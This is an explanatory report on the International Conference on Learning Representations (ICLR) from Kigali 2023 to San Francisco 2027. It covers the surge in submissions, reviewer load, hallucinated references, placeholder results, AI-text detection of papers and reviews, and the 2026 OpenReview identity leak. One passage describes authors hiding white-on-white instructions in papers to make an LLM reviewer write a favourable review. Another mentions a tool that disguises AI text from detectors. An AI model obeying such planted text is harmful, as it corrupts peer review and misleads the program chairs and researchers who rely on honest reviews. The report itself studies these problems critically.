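# ICLR since Kigali 2023 and the growth of its submissions

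## How ICLR works and where it has met since 2023

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) is one of the three main annual conferences on machine learning, along with NeurIPS and ICML. "Learning representations" means getting a computer system to learn from raw data which features matter, so that no programmer has to specify them. This now mostly means deep learning, and ICLR accepts papers on topics from optimization to robotics. It first met in Scottsdale, Arizona, in 2013.

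Ten years later, in May 2023, ICLR met in Kigali, Rwanda. It was the first major AI conference held in Africa. The organisers chose its papers from 4,938 submissions, according to insideBIGDATA's *ICLR 2023 Paper Award Winners* (2023). For ICLR 2026, in Rio de Janeiro, they chose from 19,525. Each edition is named after the year it meets, and authors submit their papers the September before.

### A paper's route to the conference

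Authors submitting to ICLR 2027 had to upload an abstract by 18 September 2026 and the full text by 25 September through OpenReview, a website where ICLR's papers, reviews and discussions are open to the public. The abstract is due first because reviewers use it to bid for the papers they want to read. ICLR's author guidelines limit the main text to nine pages and say it must not reveal who wrote it. Review is double-blind, which means that authors and reviewers do not know each other's names. If a paper breaks either rule, the organisers reject it without judging its scientific merit, which is known as a desk rejection. Authors may still post a signed version on a preprint site, so anonymity depends partly on reviewers not looking for it.

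The reviewers are researchers, and many have their own submissions because most papers must now have at least one author serve as a reviewer. Nearly every paper at ICLR 2025 received at least three reviews. The program chairs, the few people who run one year's selection and set its rules, want reviewers to judge two things separately. The 2027 chairs call these correctness (does convincing evidence support the main claims?) and significance (is the finding new, unexpected and important?). They consider correctness mostly objective, though checking it can take a huge amount of work, and significance entirely a matter of a research community's taste.

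ICLR scheduled the release of the 2027 reviews for 5 November. Reviews appear on OpenReview without the reviewers' names, and a two-week public discussion follows. Authors answer their reviewers and can upload a revised paper, which may have a tenth page. Software marks the changes, and reviewers may ignore a revision that strays too far from the original. Anyone with an OpenReview account can join the discussion, but outsiders have to sign their comments. Reviewers can also change their scores. ICLR (2025) reported that the average score for the 2025 meeting rose from 4.78 before the discussion to 5.14 after it.

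The authors and the public then leave the discussion, and the reviewers spend about three more weeks discussing the paper privately with its area chair, a senior researcher who oversees a batch of papers (about 14 on average at ICLR 2025) and recommends a decision on each. ICLR expects senior area chairs, who rank above the area chairs, to chase late reviewers, keep standards consistent across area chairs, and settle borderline papers, with the program chairs joining in on the hardest. ICLR 2026 had 1,634 area chairs and 79 senior area chairs, according to ICLR's *2026 Fact Sheet* (2026).

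Much of a paper's outcome can depend on the area chair, as happened at ICLR 2026. In the middle of the discussion period, someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview to collect the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs for a large part of the submissions, and released them. Reports of collusion attempts, threats and harassment came in immediately. The program chairs froze the discussion, reset every score to its pre-discussion value, and gave each paper a new area chair, who had to estimate where the discussion would have ended. ICLR (2026) later found that acceptances followed reviewers' opinions much as in earlier years. That is reassuring about the average paper, but less so for authors who had just persuaded a sceptical reviewer to raise a score and then lost the increase.

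ICLR 2027 is due to send authors its decisions on 16 December 2026. Those with accepted papers prepare a final version in February and present it in the spring. Rejected authors can submit elsewhere, but their paper stays on OpenReview with its reviews, and ICLR adds their names to it. If authors withdraw a paper, ICLR adds their names at once, and nobody can delete it. ICLR has had this policy since it began reviewing in the open. The 2027 program chairs think it matters more now that AI tools make it easy to produce something that looks like a paper. They think people who ask for a reviewer's time should be willing to put their names to the work, whatever the outcome. The policy also makes it easy for outsiders to study ICLR, which the chairs encourage.

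### Kigali, three years late

ICLR had planned to meet in Africa in 2020. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer at the University of Montreal and a member of ICLR's board, announced the plan in late 2018 and said African researchers found it very hard to get visas for Europe, the United States or Canada. "It's a lottery, and very often they will use any excuse to refuse access," he said in an interview quoted in VentureBeat's *Major AI conference is moving to Africa in 2020* (2018).

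The immediate background was a visa problem at that year's NeurIPS in Montreal. Timnit Gebru, cofounder of Black in AI, an organisation that promotes people of African descent in the field, said that Canada was refusing almost half of the visa applications for the group's workshop there. About 3 in 60 had been refused for the previous year's workshop in California. VentureBeat's *Canada is denying travel visas to AI researchers headed to NeurIPS again* (2019) reported that Canada turned down 15 of 44 people planning to travel to the next workshop, many on the grounds that they might not go home.

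ICLR 2020 was to be held in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia. In March, according to Synced's *Global Research* (2020), the organisers cancelled the in-person meeting because of the coronavirus and moved everything online. The 2021 and 2022 meetings were also virtual, so Kigali was the first ICLR in Africa and the first in person since New Orleans in 2019.

In *Get Ready for ICLR 2023*, the general chair and the senior program chair, Liu and Kim (2023), told the community that the Kigali meeting would cost "drastically more" than before. Prices had gone up, sponsors were giving less, three years of cheap virtual registration had left little in reserve, and the Kigali Convention Centre could hold only 2,000 people to share the cost. They cut the main programme to three days, followed by two days of workshops. Posters and talks were in person only, though the talks were livestreamed. A paper's authors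 could still stay at home if one of them bought a regular virtual registration.

Liu and Kim also added events for African researchers to the week. IndabaX Rwanda, one of several locally organised machine learning meetings across Africa, met at the conference on 4 May, jointly with Black in AI. Kaggle and the African platform Zindi, which both host data science competitions, ran a workshop and a live contest on using machine learning for social problems in Africa. The new Tiny Papers track took two-page papers to help people from more varied backgrounds take part. African researchers also helped run the main conference, including Vukosi Marivate, who leads the South African research group DSFSI (2023) and was one of the program chairs.

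### African attendance and authorship since

Kigali raised African attendance sharply for one year. There is little sign that it did more than that, although the data are thin.

The best attendance figures come from a photograph in *ICLR 2023* (kayo-gh, 2023), a post by a blogger who had moved to Kigali for graduate school. They show 261 registrations from Africa, compared with 16 at the last in-person ICLR. If the figures cover every kind of registration, Africa's share of participants rose from 0.6% to about 7%. Price was an obstacle even for kayo-gh, who lived in the host city but skipped the first three days partly because of it, and attended the last two on a pass that came with IndabaX.

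ICLR's fact sheets for 2025 and 2026 have no total for Africa, only lists of the countries with the most participants. *The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!* (2025), a critique of large AI conferences, has longer lists, in which no African country had more than 100 participants in Vienna in 2024 or in Singapore in 2025. None had more than 200 in Rio. (The critique's list for Kigali has no African country either, not even Rwanda, but its eight entries add up to 4,249 people, which is more than attended, so the list is not very reliable.) The increase in participants from a host country seems to fade quickly. Singapore had 118 participants in Vienna, 947 at home the next year, and at most 200 in Rio.

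*Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race* (Bakhtiarifard, Tözün and colleagues, 2025) splits each ICLR paper evenly among its authors' institutions and groups the institutions by national income. In the June 2026 version of its table, low-income countries, which include Rwanda and Uganda, account for 0.2 of a paper in 2024, 1.2 papers in 2025 and 0.2 of a paper in 2026, out of 5,352 that year. The figure was zero in 2018, 2019 and 2021. The years just before and after Kigali cannot be compared cleanly because the rows for 2022 and 2023 contain many more papers than ICLR accepted.

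I would not read these fractions as a measure of African research, though.

Low-income countries do not represent the continent well, because South Africa, Egypt, Nigeria and Kenya all belong to higher income groups. *The State of Computer Vision Research in Africa* (2024) traced about 88.5% of African publications in that field between 2012 and 2022 to institutions in Northern and Southern Africa, where most of the research comes from countries outside the low-income group. A count of main-conference papers also leaves out workshops, where some of the African work in Kigali appeared. DSFSI members, for example, presented a dataset for recognising names in Tshivenda, a southern African language, at the AfricaNLP workshop.

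### Vienna, Singapore and Rio

The totals in this table are from ICLR's 2026 fact sheet. The in-person figures for Kigali and Vienna are from *The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!*, and the virtual figures for those two years are the totals minus the in-person figures.

| Year | Host city | Participants | In person | Virtual | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Kigali | 3,758 | 2,015 | 1,743 | 73 |
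| 2024 | Vienna | 6,533 | 5,938 | 595 | 79 |
| 2025 | Singapore | 11,137 | 10,435 | 604 | 85 |
| 2026 | Rio de Janeiro | 9,954 | 7,054 | 2,900 | 80 |

In the Singapore row, the split does not quite add up to the total shown, because it comes from ICLR's 2025 fact sheet, which lists the total as 11,039.

Total attendance fell by about 11% from Singapore to Rio, while the number of accepted papers rose by about 45%. In-person attendance fell by about 32%, and virtual attendance grew almost fivefold. Singapore had 2.8 people on site for every accepted paper, compared with 1.3 in Rio, about the same as in Kigali. The Rio figure includes people who came only for the workshops or the exhibition, so some accepted papers probably had no author there.

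The fact sheets include no explanation for the drop. It happened partly because the many local participants in Singapore did not travel to the next conference in Brazil, where 377 participants came from the host country.

Kigali is the clearest case of a full venue, with 2,015 people in a building for 2,000. At the next two meetings, organisers reported a shortage of workshop rooms. For Vienna, Walcott-Bryant, Tadesse and colleagues accepted 20 of 103 proposals, citing the number of available rooms (*Announcing the Accepted Workshops at ICLR 2024*, 2024). Singapore had space for 40 of 122 proposals, and ICLR again cited the number of rooms. NeurIPS, which is larger, went further and held a lottery for non-author registrations at its 2024 meeting, in a Vancouver convention centre with a capacity of about 18,000.

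### San Francisco, 2027

ICLR 2027 will meet at the Moscone Center in San Francisco, the first ICLR in the United States since New Orleans. ICLR plans three days of talks and posters, followed by in-person workshops on 29 and 30 April. If the program chairs accept only as many papers as they did for 2026, each of the three main days will have about 1,800 papers. By early December, ICLR had not posted details of the venue, and registration was to open on 23 December. It had already asked people to book hotels through its portal, because it must commit to blocks of rooms before it can bring the conference to a city.

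The choice of San Francisco makes travel easier for participants from the United States, the largest national group in 2026 with 2,375 people. For many others, it brings back the visa problem that led ICLR to meet in Africa. Waits for a US visa interview exceeded two years in some countries, according to *Recent Advances, Applications and Open Challenges in Machine Learning for Health* (2025), a report on discussions at a 2024 research symposium. That figure is almost two years old, and waits may have changed since. Still, an author who learns of an acceptance on 16 December has only a little over four months until the conference opens. For Rio, ICLR (2026) gave visa invitation letters only to people who had registered to attend in person. If it keeps that rule, nobody can get a letter for San Francisco before 23 December.

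## What the counts show about papers, reviewers and topics

ICLR received almost four times as many papers for its 2026 meeting as for the 2023 meeting in Kigali. Growth sped up every year, from 47% for 2024 to 60% for 2025 and 68% for 2026. The acceptance rate stayed between 31% and 32% through 2025, then fell by more than four percentage points for 2026.

The 2025 and 2026 figures in the table come from ICLR's 2026 fact sheet. The 2024 submission count is also official and is tabulated in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026). The 2023 submission count comes from insideBIGDATA. The 2023 and 2024 acceptances and the last column come from Paper Copilot, a website that tallies conference papers from OpenReview's records.

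| Edition | Submissions | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Submissions by Paper Copilot's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,938 | 1,575 | 31.9% | 4,955 |
| 2024 | 7,262 | 2,260 | 31.1% | 7,304 |
| 2025 | 11,603 | 3,704 | 31.9% | 11,672 |
| 2026 | 19,525 | 5,357 | 27.4% | 19,814 |

The two counts of submissions differ by at most 1.5%, probably because they cover slightly different sets of papers. ICLR counts only valid submissions in the correct format. Paper Copilot counts every paper that OpenReview shows as accepted, rejected, withdrawn or desk-rejected. For 2026 it has 907 desk rejections, while ICLR has 779. The total also depends on when it was counted. In October 2025, before the reviews were out, a forum user called root gave a total of 19,797 in *ICLR 2026 Submission Storm*.

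ICLR's own figures also differ slightly. The fact sheet lists 5,357 acceptances and the program chairs' retrospective lists 5,355, as *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) points out. The retrospective's desk rejections, withdrawals and decisions add up to 59 more than its total, so some papers may be counted in two categories. None of this affects the trend. Submissions grew 68% from 2025 to 2026 by the official count and 70% by Paper Copilot's.

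### Which papers to divide by

The choice of denominator affects the acceptance rate far more. ICLR's retrospective gives the 27.4% rate in a sentence about papers that received a decision, but it is a share of all 19,525 submissions. Authors withdrew 5,042 papers before a decision. The program chairs accepted 5,355 of the 13,763 papers that received a decision, or 38.9%.

For someone deciding whether to submit, 27.4% is the better guide because authors seem to withdraw mostly after bad reviews. In Paper Copilot's data from late January 2026, withdrawn papers had an average score of 3.36, compared with 3.96 for rejected papers and 5.39 for accepted papers.

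By Paper Copilot's counts, the acceptance rate among decided papers fell from 43.0% to 38.8% in 2026, either because the papers were weaker or because the chairs were stricter. By my arithmetic, that accounts for a little over 60% of the fall in the overall acceptance rate. Most of the rest comes from desk rejections, which rose from 1.3% to 4.6% of submissions, partly because the chairs rejected papers citing works that do not exist. The share of papers withdrawn barely changed, at about 26%.

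### The figure for 2027

No official count of submissions to ICLR 2027 seems to be public yet. A widely shared figure, 55,972, could well be the combined total for 2013 to 2026, and is probably not a count of 2027 submissions. It comes from a table that the AI researcher Denny Zhou posted with the statement that ICLR 2027 had received more submissions than all previous editions combined. Hiemstra (2026) shared a screenshot of it on Mastodon. The table starts with 67 submissions in 2013 and ends with 55,972 beside the year 2026. ICLR 2026 alone had fewer than 20,000 submissions, but Paper Copilot's yearly counts from 2013 to 2026 add up to 55,993. If the figure is a running total, Zhou's statement means that ICLR 2027 received more than 55,972 submissions.

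Hiemstra put the number of submissions for 2027 at 60,000. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026) write in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* that submissions "look set to exceed 60,000", citing a Nature report of 13 October. That would be about three times the 2026 total, despite new limits on how many papers an author may submit.

Both figures date from October, after the full-paper deadline, but neither Hiemstra nor Arbuzov and colleagues say whether their figures include abstracts never followed by a paper. If the figures count only full papers, the official total may be only slightly lower; the forum count from October 2025 was 1.4% above the final one. If they include abandoned abstracts, the drop could be much larger. The number of papers under review is probably smaller still. According to Times Higher Education's *Anger at ‘arbitrary’ conference rejections after submissions soar*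 (2026), ICLR defended some culling as necessary after an "influx of poorly written AI-generated" work.

### Reviewers and area chairs

ICLR has found new area chairs about as fast as it has received new papers. It has had more trouble with reviewers.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed reviewers | 8,950 | 18,325 | 21,674 |
| Area chairs | 624 | 823 | 1,634 |
| Submissions per listed reviewer | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
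| Submissions per area chair | 11.6 | 14.1 | 11.9 |

The number of reviewers doubled for 2025, partly because ICLR required authors to help with the reviewing. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) notes that this was the first year of that rule. For 2026, the number of listed reviewers rose by only 18%, while submissions rose by 68% and area chairs by 99%.

Requiring authors to review works only if they are qualified, and many of the new authors are not. ICLR's 2027 program chairs found that about 20% of 2026 submissions had no author on the final list of reviewers and chairs, and they expected the share to be much higher for 2027.

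ICLR added only eight senior area chairs between 2025 and 2026, so submissions per chair rose from 163 to 247. *Position: Want Better ML Reviews?* (2026) argues that at machine learning conferences generally, few senior area chairs could go through the content and reviews of so many papers, though conferences often leave them to reject borderline ones for lack of space.

A ratio of 0.90 submissions per reviewer may sound light, but each paper needs several reviews. ICLR has had close to four per paper since 2021, according to *Execution and Evaluation*. For 2026, 18,054 people delivered 76,139 reviews, or 4.2 each. This fits with Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025), which cites Nature as reporting that reviewers were assigned five papers each and had two weeks to review them. (The 18,054 are 3,620 fewer than the listed reviewers. Some people on the list presumably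 never delivered a review, but the two documents may also define a reviewer differently, and *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* does not combine their counts.)

Arbuzov and colleagues assume that a proper review takes two hours. At that rate, the 2026 reviews took about 152,000 hours, or 76 years of full-time work. In 2025, 72.9% of ICLR's reviews arrived within a single week, according to *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026). At TMLR, a machine learning journal, the busiest week accounted for 1.24% of reviews.

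To review 60,000 papers with as many reviews per paper as in 2026, ICLR would need about 55,000 people writing 4.2 reviews each. That is about three times the number who delivered reviews for 2026. With three reviews per paper, it would need about 43,000 people.

### What the papers are about

Large language models (LLMs), AI systems that are trained on text and can write and analyse prose and code, are the most common subject by authors' own keywords. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview* counts each spelling separately. "Large Language Models" is the top keyword, with 1,053 papers, or 5.3% of submissions. The other spellings are "LLM" (726), "Large Language Model" (459), "large language models" (382) and "LLMs" (329). Together, the five make 2,949 entries, equal to 14.9% of submissions. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, comes second with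 1,200 entries in two spellings.

I think the 14.9% is more likely to be too low than too high as a measure of how much of ICLR is now about LLMs. Authors write their own keywords, and someone whose paper is about making chatbots reason better may choose only "reasoning" and "reinforcement learning". The 335 entries for "benchmark" probably also include many tests of LLMs that don't have an LLM keyword. The figure could still be too high, since an author can list both "LLM" and "Large Language Models" for the same paper, and some authors use the keyword when an LLM is only a tool in the work.

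These figures cover one year, so they cannot show how fast the subject has grown since Kigali. They also do not show how much of the work concerns AI alignment and safety. ICLR has a subject area for that, but no safety term is among the eight most common keywords. Counting by subject area would avoid the spelling problem, but a paper on LLMs can belong to almost any area.

China leads Paper Copilot's tally of countries with 11,395 entries, compared with 5,251 for the United States and 938 for South Korea. Paper Copilot does not define an entry, and the totals for the eight countries it lists add up to slightly more than the number of submissions, so the figures are best read as a ranking. The United States ranked first and China second among participants in Rio.

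### Growth at other conferences

ICLR's growth for 2026 was not exceptional. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, reports that AAAI, a broader AI conference, received nearly 29,000 submissions from 75,000 authors for its 2026 meeting, about twice as many papers as the year before. ICML had over 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers, according to Dudík (2026) in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, and its paper count also more than doubled from 2025. *Rejoinder* (2026), whose authors include organisers of ICML 2023, gives a higher count of 26,600 valid submissions. NeurIPS submissions grew more slowly, by 42%, but reached 30,709.

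Over a longer period, ICLR has been catching up with NeurIPS. It had about a third as many submissions for 2021 and nearly two-thirds as many for 2026. With 60,000 for 2027, it would have almost twice as many as NeurIPS 2026. ICLR's supply of reviewers in 2026 was not unusually poor. ICML had about 1.4 papers per reviewer, and AAAI, which tripled its program committee to 28,000 people, had about one per member.

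### Why submissions grew

The 2027 program chairs write that much of the growth came before AI tools were capable enough to play a substantive part in research. The early figures support this. Authors submitted their papers for Kigali in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and submissions had already risen tenfold in six years, from 490 for 2017. They grew by an average of 47% a year over that period, and by 47% again for 2024. If that pace had continued, ICLR would have received about 15,700 papers for 2026, not so far below the actual 19,525.

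This comparison depends on the starting year, however. Submissions grew by only 16% for 2021 and 14% for 2022, so starting from 2020 gives an average of 24% a year and a forecast of about 9,400 papers for 2026. Growth for 2027 is well above both trends. Even the faster one gives only about 23,000 papers, well under half of 60,000.

Submissions have grown partly because there are more researchers, but each researcher also publishes more. *The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!* found that the number of papers per author per year more than doubled in a decade, to over 4.5. Larger teams could explain some of that increase, since a paper with ten authors counts once for each of them.

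Resubmission may matter too. About 14,200 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 were not accepted, and many of them have presumably gone on to another conference. *Science Utopia?* (2026) simulated a research community with LLMs. After ten simulated years, the community produced 193 submissions a year in the baseline, 364 when only population growth was added, and 489 when only resubmission of rejected papers was added. Population growth left the workload at about two reviews per active reviewer, close to the baseline. Resubmission raised it to 6.64, because it adds papers without adding reviewers.

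ICLR's number of papers per reviewer could be rising because more people are submitting, and not only because of resubmission. Newcomers to ICLR often do not qualify as reviewers, as the 20% of papers with no qualifying author show.

The preprint site arXiv offers a better check on resubmission, because a conference rejection gives authors no reason to post the same paper there again. 闻乐 (2026) reported in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI that monthly submissions to arXiv rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and that its main AI category grew more than sixfold in two years. If the 60,000 figure is right, ICLR's submissions grew about fivefold between the same two Septembers. This suggests that most of ICLR's recent increase is new papers, though authors may also have moved into arXiv's AI category from others.

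New papers may contain little new research. The site's staff complained of thin papers and of "salami papers", which authors produce by splitting one piece of work into several submissions. ICML's 2026 organisers described the same practice and thought generative AI was making it worse. The ICLR chairs also blame competition for jobs, which they think pushes both established researchers and newcomers to use AI tools to produce more papers.

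The size of the AI effect is uncertain. Briefly's *How AI slop is causing a crisis in computer science*, a digest of a Nature report, cites research linking LLM adoption to productivity gains of up to 89.3%. Even if every author had gained that much in a single year, submissions would not quite have doubled, so a tripling for 2027 would need either stronger tools or many more authors. Both are plausible, because AI agents improved greatly during 2026 and the chairs say the tools now work even for people who cannot verify a paper's main claims.

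That last group shows why yearly totals cannot separate the causes. Someone who enters the field because an AI tool can write the paper is both a new researcher and an effect of AI, and if the paper is rejected, the same tool makes it easier to rewrite and resubmit. To separate the causes, researchers would have to follow individual authors and papers from one conference to the next. ICLR's public archive lets them do this for papers that return to ICLR, but a paper looks new when it reaches ICLR if another conference rejected it without making the rejection public.

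## What the papers and reviews themselves show

ICLR's papers and reviews are public, so anyone can search them for signs of careless or automated work. Some of this evidence is strong because it is easy to verify, such as a citation to a paper that doesn't exist. It is much harder to establish who wrote a review.

In August 2025, the program chairs for ICLR 2026 allowed authors and reviewers to use LLMs if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the output. An LLM could produce an entire piece of research, as long as a human author was accountable for it. Reviewers could use one to improve their grammar and clarity. A reviewer who had an LLM write the whole review would be responsible for any falsehoods in it, and could have all their own submissions rejected if they had broken the confidentiality of an unpublished paper.

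Some authors had started to hide instructions in their papers for an LLM to write a positive review, for example in white text on a white background. The chairs treated this as attempted collusion and would hold the reviewer accountable too if the trick worked.

ICLR could not directly see who was following the disclosure rule. The chairs enforced their policy largely by flagging reviews that an LLM had probably written and by looking for hallucinated references, citations to works that do not exist.

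### Hallucinated references

To check references, software extracted them from each submission and looked them up in several bibliographic databases and on the web. It raised many false alarms, for example when authors had translated a real paper's non-English title into English. Area chairs therefore looked at the flagged references, and the program chairs then checked all of them by hand. At least three people examined each flagged paper. If they confirmed a hallucinated reference, the chairs desk-rejected the paper, and its authors could appeal.

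ICLR's retrospective does not show how many of the 779 desk rejections came from this check.

GPTZero, which sells AI-text detection and a citation checker, did its own search while the papers were under review. *GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions*, by Esau, Shmatko and colleagues, describes a scan of 300 papers. The software flagged 90, and people confirmed at least one hallucinated reference in 50 of them. The company does not explain how it chose the 300. If they were a random sample, about 3,250 submissions would have had the problem, over four times the number of desk rejections, but the company expected to find only "100s" more.

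The total also depends on what counts as hallucinated. One of the 50 papers cites an "MIT Climate Group" with a link to example.com. Another cites a well-known test of language models, with the first three authors right and the last seven wrong. In a third paper's citation, the authors and conference match a real paper, but the title is somewhat different and the year is wrong, which could be an ordinary mistake.

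Esau and colleagues warn that ICLR might have accepted some of these papers, and two had an average score of 8 out of 10. But most were unlikely to be accepted, since half averaged 3.0 or lower and only four scored above 5.39, the average for accepted papers in Paper Copilot's data.

A hallucinated reference shows that nobody checked it properly, which is a reason to look harder at the rest of the paper, but it does not show that the research is fake. NeurIPS, where similar references were found, told Fortune (2026) that authors may have given an LLM a partial description of a paper and asked for a formatted reference. GPTZero benefited from the episode. Its chief executive told Fortune that ICLR had hired the company to check future submissions.

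The best comparison comes from computational linguistics. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (*HalluCitation Matters*, 2026) checked every paper published at ACL, NAACL and EMNLP in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 had at least one hallucinated reference, and half of those were from EMNLP 2025, the most recent meeting.

Outsiders would struggle to do the same for the versions of papers that ICLR 2026 reviewers read. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) explains that OpenReview shows only the final version of an accepted paper, in which the authors may have corrected their references. The study recovered 16 earlier versions from the Internet Archive.

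### Placeholder results

In October 2026 Nihar Shah, a Carnegie Mellon researcher who studies peer review, posted a list of 20 ICLR 2027 submissions with placeholder results or entries still marked "TBD" (to be determined). One table came with the note "All numerical results are hypothetical and must be replaced with actual experimental results." Another paper's abstract had a gap labelled "TBD: principal findings, effect sizes, confidence intervals, and scope."

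*Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) used an automated search to find the papers. Shah checked the matches by hand and dropped many ambiguous ones. The 20 papers vary in severity. About ten contain numbers that, according to their own captions or notes, were illustrative or still had to be replaced. Two others mention TBD entries, but Shah could not find any in them. In another, the placeholders are only zeros in place of error margins that earlier work had not reported.

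Shah does not say how many submissions the search covered, so the list can't show what share of them had this problem. Twenty papers would be a tiny share of tens of thousands, but the search would have missed anyone who invented the same numbers and deleted the note.

Shah warns that the notes do not establish whether AI was involved, whether anyone ran the experiments, or whether anyone meant to mislead. Some authors may have uploaded an old draft by mistake. A similar note in a preprint on Shah's longer list reads "replace with your real runs later", which sounds like a chatbot addressing its user, though a co-author could also have written it.

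### AI-written papers

ICLR also ran AI-text detectors on the 2026 submissions and sent area chairs the ones with a high proportion of apparently generated text. In November 2025, it promised to desk-reject papers that made extensive, undisclosed use of LLMs. But because detectors make mistakes, it would act only if an area chair or senior area chair found concrete evidence, such as false claims or hallucinated references. A paper that an LLM wrote without obvious errors would therefore probably not be rejected under this policy.

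Pangram, another company that sells AI-text detection, published the best-known estimates that month, after a bounty was offered for the analysis. Its software divides a paper into segments and classifies each one. Emi (2025) reports in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* that 61% of submissions were mostly human-written and 9% had more than half their text in segments classed as AI-generated. Several hundred appeared to be entirely AI-generated. Reviewers gave lower scores to papers with more AI text.

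NeurIPS used Pangram on its 2026 position papers, which argue for a view instead of presenting new research, and 28.2% of them scored 100%. NeurIPS explained that this score means every segment of a paper contains text that the software classifies as AI-generated, so an LLM did not necessarily write every word. Earlier tests had classified only 1% of the papers accepted for ICLR 2026 as AI-generated.

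### Who wrote the reviews

ICLR 2026 had more than 75,000 reviews, too many for the program chairs to rely on people alone to find the bad ones. They ran two AI-text detectors on every review and told area chairs only about those that both detectors had flagged as entirely LLM-generated. Area chairs could still judge a flagged review to be sound. The program chairs compared this to their usual practice of pointing out very short reviews. Their retrospective does not include the number of flagged reviews.

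Pangram estimated that 21% of the reviews, or 15,899, were fully AI-generated, and that more than half involved AI. Its software sorted each review into one of five categories, from fully human-written to fully AI-generated. As a control, Emi ran the software on reviews from 2022. It labelled none of them fully AI-generated, and about 1 in 10,000 heavily AI-edited.

That control shows that the software rarely mistakes purely human writing for AI writing. It doesn't show how the software labels reviews that a person and an LLM wrote together, because hardly anyone wrote reviews that way in 2022. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), Saha, Juneja and colleagues tested this with reviews from 2017 and earlier. They had LLMs polish some reviews. They reduced others to their key points and had an LLM expand these to about four times the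 length. On the harder of their two test sets, Pangram labelled 3.1% of the polished reviews and 92.6% of the expanded ones as AI.

Careful polishing can explain only about three of Pangram's 21 percentage points, even if every reviewer did it. Reviews in which an LLM expanded a person's notes could explain a lot more. The 21% is best read as an estimate of how many reviews were mostly worded by an LLM. It doesn't measure how many reviewers also left the judgement to the LLM. The true share of LLM-worded reviews could be higher, since Saha and colleagues found that a commercial tool for disguising AI text cut the share of generated reviews that Pangram labelled as AI from 100% to 44.6%.

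AI-generated reviews gave higher scores on average, and Emi thinks this shows that many reviewers left the judgement to AI. If they were only using AI to reword their own opinions, Emi argues, the averages would be the same. This assumes that reviewers who use AI would otherwise score papers like everyone else, but they may be less experienced, or more lenient when they are short of time. Pangram also has an interest in the answer, and the post ends by urging conferences to adopt AI detection.

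The chairs require two detectors to agree, which makes false accusations less likely. Saha and colleagues also tested GPTZero's detector, which labelled 3.4% of polished reviews as AI. If its mistakes were unrelated to Pangram's, both would wrongly flag only about 0.1% of polished reviews. But the two detectors probably tend to misclassify the same reviews, so the actual rate would be higher.

Different detectors can also produce very different trends. In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) ran two others, MELD and GigaCheck, on ICLR reviews. The table shows the share of reviews each flagged and a measure of how much reviews of the same paper overlap.

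| Edition | Flagged by MELD | Flagged by GigaCheck | Overlap between reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 10.8% |
| 2024 | 6.1% | 5.8% | 8.9% |
| 2025 | 17.8% | 15.9% | 9.1% |
| 2026 | 44.6% | 16.5% | 12.0% |
| 2027 | 62.7% | 16.8% | 21.3% |

(The figures for 2026 and 2027 come from reviews collected during the discussion period and include papers that authors later withdrew. Those for earlier years come from final reviews, so the comparison between 2026 and 2027 is the cleanest.)

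The detectors give similar results until 2025 and then diverge, partly because they treat AI-polished reviews differently. MELD flagged 39.5% of human reviews that an LLM had only polished, while GigaCheck flagged 7.7%. MELD therefore comes closer to measuring any substantial AI use, and GigaCheck to measuring full generation. Interpreted this way, their results fit Pangram's two figures for 2026 fairly well, and would mean that AI editing spread further for 2027 while the share of fully generated reviews barely changed. But GigaCheck missed about a third of one set of fully generated reviews, so its flat trend is weak evidence that the share held steady.

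The rise in overlap between reviews is more worrying. Gusev had an LLM list the problems raised in each review and match those that were the same. Overlap is the number of problems two reviews share, divided by the number in the review with fewer. It rose from 12.0% to 21.3% in one year, and the number of new problems that a third review added fell from 6.12 to 5.46. Overlap also rose when the analysis was repeated on a smaller sample with each of three other LLMs.

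AI use probably explains part of the rise in overlap. Across 2026 and 2027, two reviews of the same paper overlapped 4.5 percentage points more when MELD flagged both than when it flagged neither. Rewriting human reviews with an LLM while preserving their content raised overlap by less than one percentage point, so a shared writing style cannot explain much of the gap. But overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%. MELD may have missed AI use in some of them. ICLR also changed its review form for 2027 to ask for "critical" strengths and weaknesses, which may have led reviewers to concentrate on the same few problems.

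Another sign of LLM use in reviewing, one that doesn't depend on AI-text detectors, is the share of criticisms drawn from a paper's appendix. Ghosh, Saim and Jiang, whose work Gusev cites, found that this share is more than half for LLM reviewers. In the ICLR reviews they sampled, it rose from 11.3% for 2026 to 27.6% for 2027.

The complaints that authors posted when the ICLR 2027 reviews appeared are much weaker evidence. A round-up published in November 2026 by the Chinese technology outlet Jiqizhixin includes a reviewer who asked for an explanation of "standard deviation" and a review that opened with "Certainly! Here is a review of the paper". The first post did not include the full review, so the question may have been more sensible than it sounds, and the second could be a joke. People share the strangest reviews they get, and Gusev's sample for 2027 alone has 125,850 reviews, so a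 handful of posts cannot show how common such reviews are.

Researchers could test one complaint. Jiaxin Pei of the University of Texas at Austin said that AI reviewers can find a hundred limitations in any paper, including the best ones ever written, but seem unable to tell which limitations matter.

### The OpenReview leak

The leak during the ICLR 2026 discussion period began with a flaw in OpenReview's API, which lets other programs request data from the site. According to OpenReview's statement, quoted by the website Atoms, a profile search function gave access to the identities of people who should have been anonymous. The flaw affected every conference on the site.

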